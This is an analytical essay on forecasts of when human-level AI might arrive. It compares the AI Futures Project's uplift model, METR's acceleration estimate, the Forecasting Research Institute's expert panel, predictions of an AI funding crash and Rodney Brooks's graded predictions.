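These forecasts are conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the group had been unclear about this before, and that some members were already assuming it even though their published notes implied the opposite. The group chose this condition because it thought the resulting forecasts would be more informative than guesses about how much governments or others might slow AI down. So the dates in the table are estimates of when the technology alone would allow an automated coder, and any delay would be counted from those dates.

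The forecasts do include technical obstacles. Lifland's date for a 90 percent chance, 2070, reflects doubt about the technology, because his forecast assumes conditions that rule out most other causes of delay. He moved his forecast later to allow for mistakes in the model and a shortage of good training data. Halstead thought AI's grasp of what is true and what its users want might improve more slowly than its technical skill. That would fit the poor judgement Epoch AI found when it tested AI on its own staff's work.

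The simplest version of their model starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a fixed interval. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The wait is then 5 × log₂(19/1), or about 21 months, ending in May 2028. Requiring an uplift of 32 instead would add only about four months. Starting from an uplift of 1.04, which he considers roughly the lowest plausible value, would more than double the wait, to 44 months. Because the simple model assumes the trend continues through the last and hardest tasks, it makes them look quick to automate. The full model has a parameter for a long tail of coding tasks that AI masters late, but its value is also a judgement.

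By November the group expected faster progress. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI's own contribution accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In Kokotajlo's model less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been under 4 percent. All the forecasters now thought that a superhuman AI researcher, good enough to replace a company's human researchers, would probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

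METR's estimate is highly uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the bottom of that range AI's contribution would be a factor of only about 1.2. A week after the update, Epoch AI reported that the newest public models still could not do its staff's tasks to the standard of an employee. AI would have to meet that standard to automate all white-collar work, though not to speed up a laboratory.

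The November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which does not exclude a funding bust, because a bust would not be deliberate. A bust would make little difference to a date in 2027, because builders would finish most of the data centres already under construction. Funding matters much more if the forecasters are wrong about the technology and AI needs several more rounds of investment.

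Their dates also change quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August the median was November 2027. This shift of about two years took less than a year and is as large as the delay a moderate funding slowdown might cause. Matthew Barnett's 2022 forecast is more useful for measuring an expected delay because he gave dates with and without interruptions, about eight years apart.

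### A panel that allows for everything

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the institute's survey from April and May 2026. The institute did not ask panelists to assume that development would go smoothly, so their answers should allow for delays from funding, law and hard tasks. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

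People often quote the 2050 date without its condition. Combining the two answers gives about a 40 percent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). If the chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it would reach 50 percent in about 2057. These figures are approximate because the medians come from separate questions.

To count as AGI under the panel's definition, a system must outperform 90 percent of professionals on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. For office work, this is a higher standard than human-level AI, which only has to equal people. But the definition leaves out physical work, where AI could well take longer to reach human level.

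The question also requires panellists to predict other people's opinions. A panellist might expect AI to meet the definition in 2045 but the majority to acknowledge this only in 2050. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the panel's use of such questions. A reader replied that asking people about others' views can produce more honest answers. That may be true, but the forecasts would still include the delay before the majority agrees.

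The same survey asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but the institute's summary does not show how much of the wait until 2050 is due to each obstacle. Subtracting the AI Futures dates from the panel's would not give the expected delay either, because the definitions differ and the panellists may think the technology itself is harder. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributed about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' predictions.

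Survey forecasts have moved even further than Kokotajlo's. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 between two surveys a year apart. Few respondents can have learned enough about practical obstacles in one year to justify a 48-year change, so such distant dates are weak evidence of how long a delay would last.

### Forecasts of a crash

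Predictions of an AI crash are usually about money rather than the date of human-level AI. A writer on the forum LessWrong put the chance of a crash by August 2029 at over 80 percent, and later at over 90. He defined a crash as a large drop in AI investment and a collapse in AI companies' share prices, both lasting at least three months. He then cut his estimate to 40 percent, saying he had underestimated how much influence technology leaders would gain over the US government. He later raised it in stages to 70 percent, as Microsoft cancelled data-centre deals and cheaper competitors appeared.

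His willingness to revise in public is useful, but it also shows how little evidence anyone has. The fall in chipmakers' shares in autumn 2026 did not fulfil the prediction, because companies kept raising their investment. A brief crash could fulfil it and have almost no effect on AI research. If a crash would delay human-level AI by two years, raising the probability of a crash from 40 to 70 percent raises the expected delay from 0.8 to 1.4 years. Whether investment stays low for three months or five years matters more than that change in probability.

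*Finance and AI Timelines*, an essay from spring 2025, describes how a falling market might slow research even at companies that survive. Investors would demand profits, so the companies would move staff and computers from building an automated AI researcher, which earns nothing until it works, to products such as customer-service chatbots. The essay offers this shift, coming within 12 to 18 months, as an alternative to the fast scenarios.

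That period has passed without a general retreat from research. OpenAI was worth $260 billion then, and in December 2026 it was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Coding has turned out to be both a leading source of revenue and a large part of AI research, whereas the essay assumed that the skills customers pay for are very different from those research needs. Pressure for profits therefore need not draw companies as far from their long-term goal as the essay expected. It could still slow research in a deeper downturn, if a company sold computing time that its researchers would otherwise use.

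### A crash as cause and as evidence

In October 2025 a user of the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether a burst AI bubble would change people's minds about how soon AGI would come. One reply gave two reasons it might. A crash would leave developers with less money, which could cause a delay. It could also be evidence that investors had discovered something discouraging about the technology, in which case human-level AI was already further away than people had thought.

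A crash is weaker evidence that hard tasks will delay AI if it was likely to happen even without such a delay. Suppose someone gives a 30 percent chance that hard tasks will hold AI back for a decade. She thinks a crash has an 80 percent chance if they do and a 50 percent chance if they don't. After a crash, she should raise her estimate of a delay from 30 percent to 41 percent (0.24/0.59). If no crash comes, she should lower it to 15 percent (0.06/0.41). The reply made the same point, that anyone who would lengthen their forecast after a collapse should have shortened it during the boom.

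How much a crash reveals about AI also depends on its cause. The reply's list of things that could burst a bubble without revealing much about AI includes export controls on rare earths, trouble in Taiwan and one struggling company's decision to give up. A crash would be much stronger evidence if it came after sales fell because customers kept having to redo the AI's work. OpenAI's flat revenue in autumn 2026 is somewhere in between, since investors seem to have seen it as a problem with one company rather than with AI.

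Adding the delay from practical obstacles to the delay from a funding crash can count the same years twice. Suppose some tasks need ten more years of research however much companies spend, and disappointment over those tasks causes a funding crash that stops compute from growing for two years. Human-level AI still arrives after ten years, not twelve. The crash adds its full two years only if progress on the hardest tasks depended on more compute.

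### Whose forecasts have held up

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who argued that self-driving cars would have to come before human-level AI, has the longest public record among cautious forecasters. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about cars, robots, AI and space travel, and he has graded them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he judged that they had held up "pretty well", though overall they were slightly too optimistic. He admitted that he had not foreseen language models, but he had predicted that AI's next big idea would be generally accepted no earlier than 2023 and by 2027.

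Most of Brooks's predictions have the form "no earlier than", which makes them easier to get right. In 2018 he wrote that before 2028 no robot would physically help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) he counted this as correct 18 months early, because nobody had reliably demonstrated even one such task. The prediction would be equally correct if the robot came in 2029 or 2059. Its success is good evidence against the optimists of 2018, but it does not show how long after 2028 such a robot will arrive.

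Brooks also grades himself, and some of his decisions are debatable. He predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo has done this for years. Brooks applies the label "hemming and hawing" when companies seem to have delivered what they promised but people still help out of sight, citing Waymo's remote staff as an example. He is right that those staff matter, but a stricter judge could call the prediction about ten years too pessimistic.

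But forecasters have underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected the longest 80 percent time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The same experts gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, although a horizon that doubled every seven months would grow from 3.1 to eight hours in less than a year.

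Forecasts of fast progress have a mixed record. AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, described AI taking over its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75 percent. At that pace, two years of the scenario would take two years and eight months. By November the group thought that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario, but this was based on an uncertain estimate from METR.

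Human-level AI has not arrived yet, so we can judge these forecasters only by their records on smaller questions. Brooks has been most accurate about machines that work among people, while forecasters who expect human-level AI soon have been most accurate about what software can do in tests. Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" over the ten years to 2036. Human-level AI has to do nearly all physical work too, so if he is right, it will not arrive before then, even if the AI Futures Project is right about office work.
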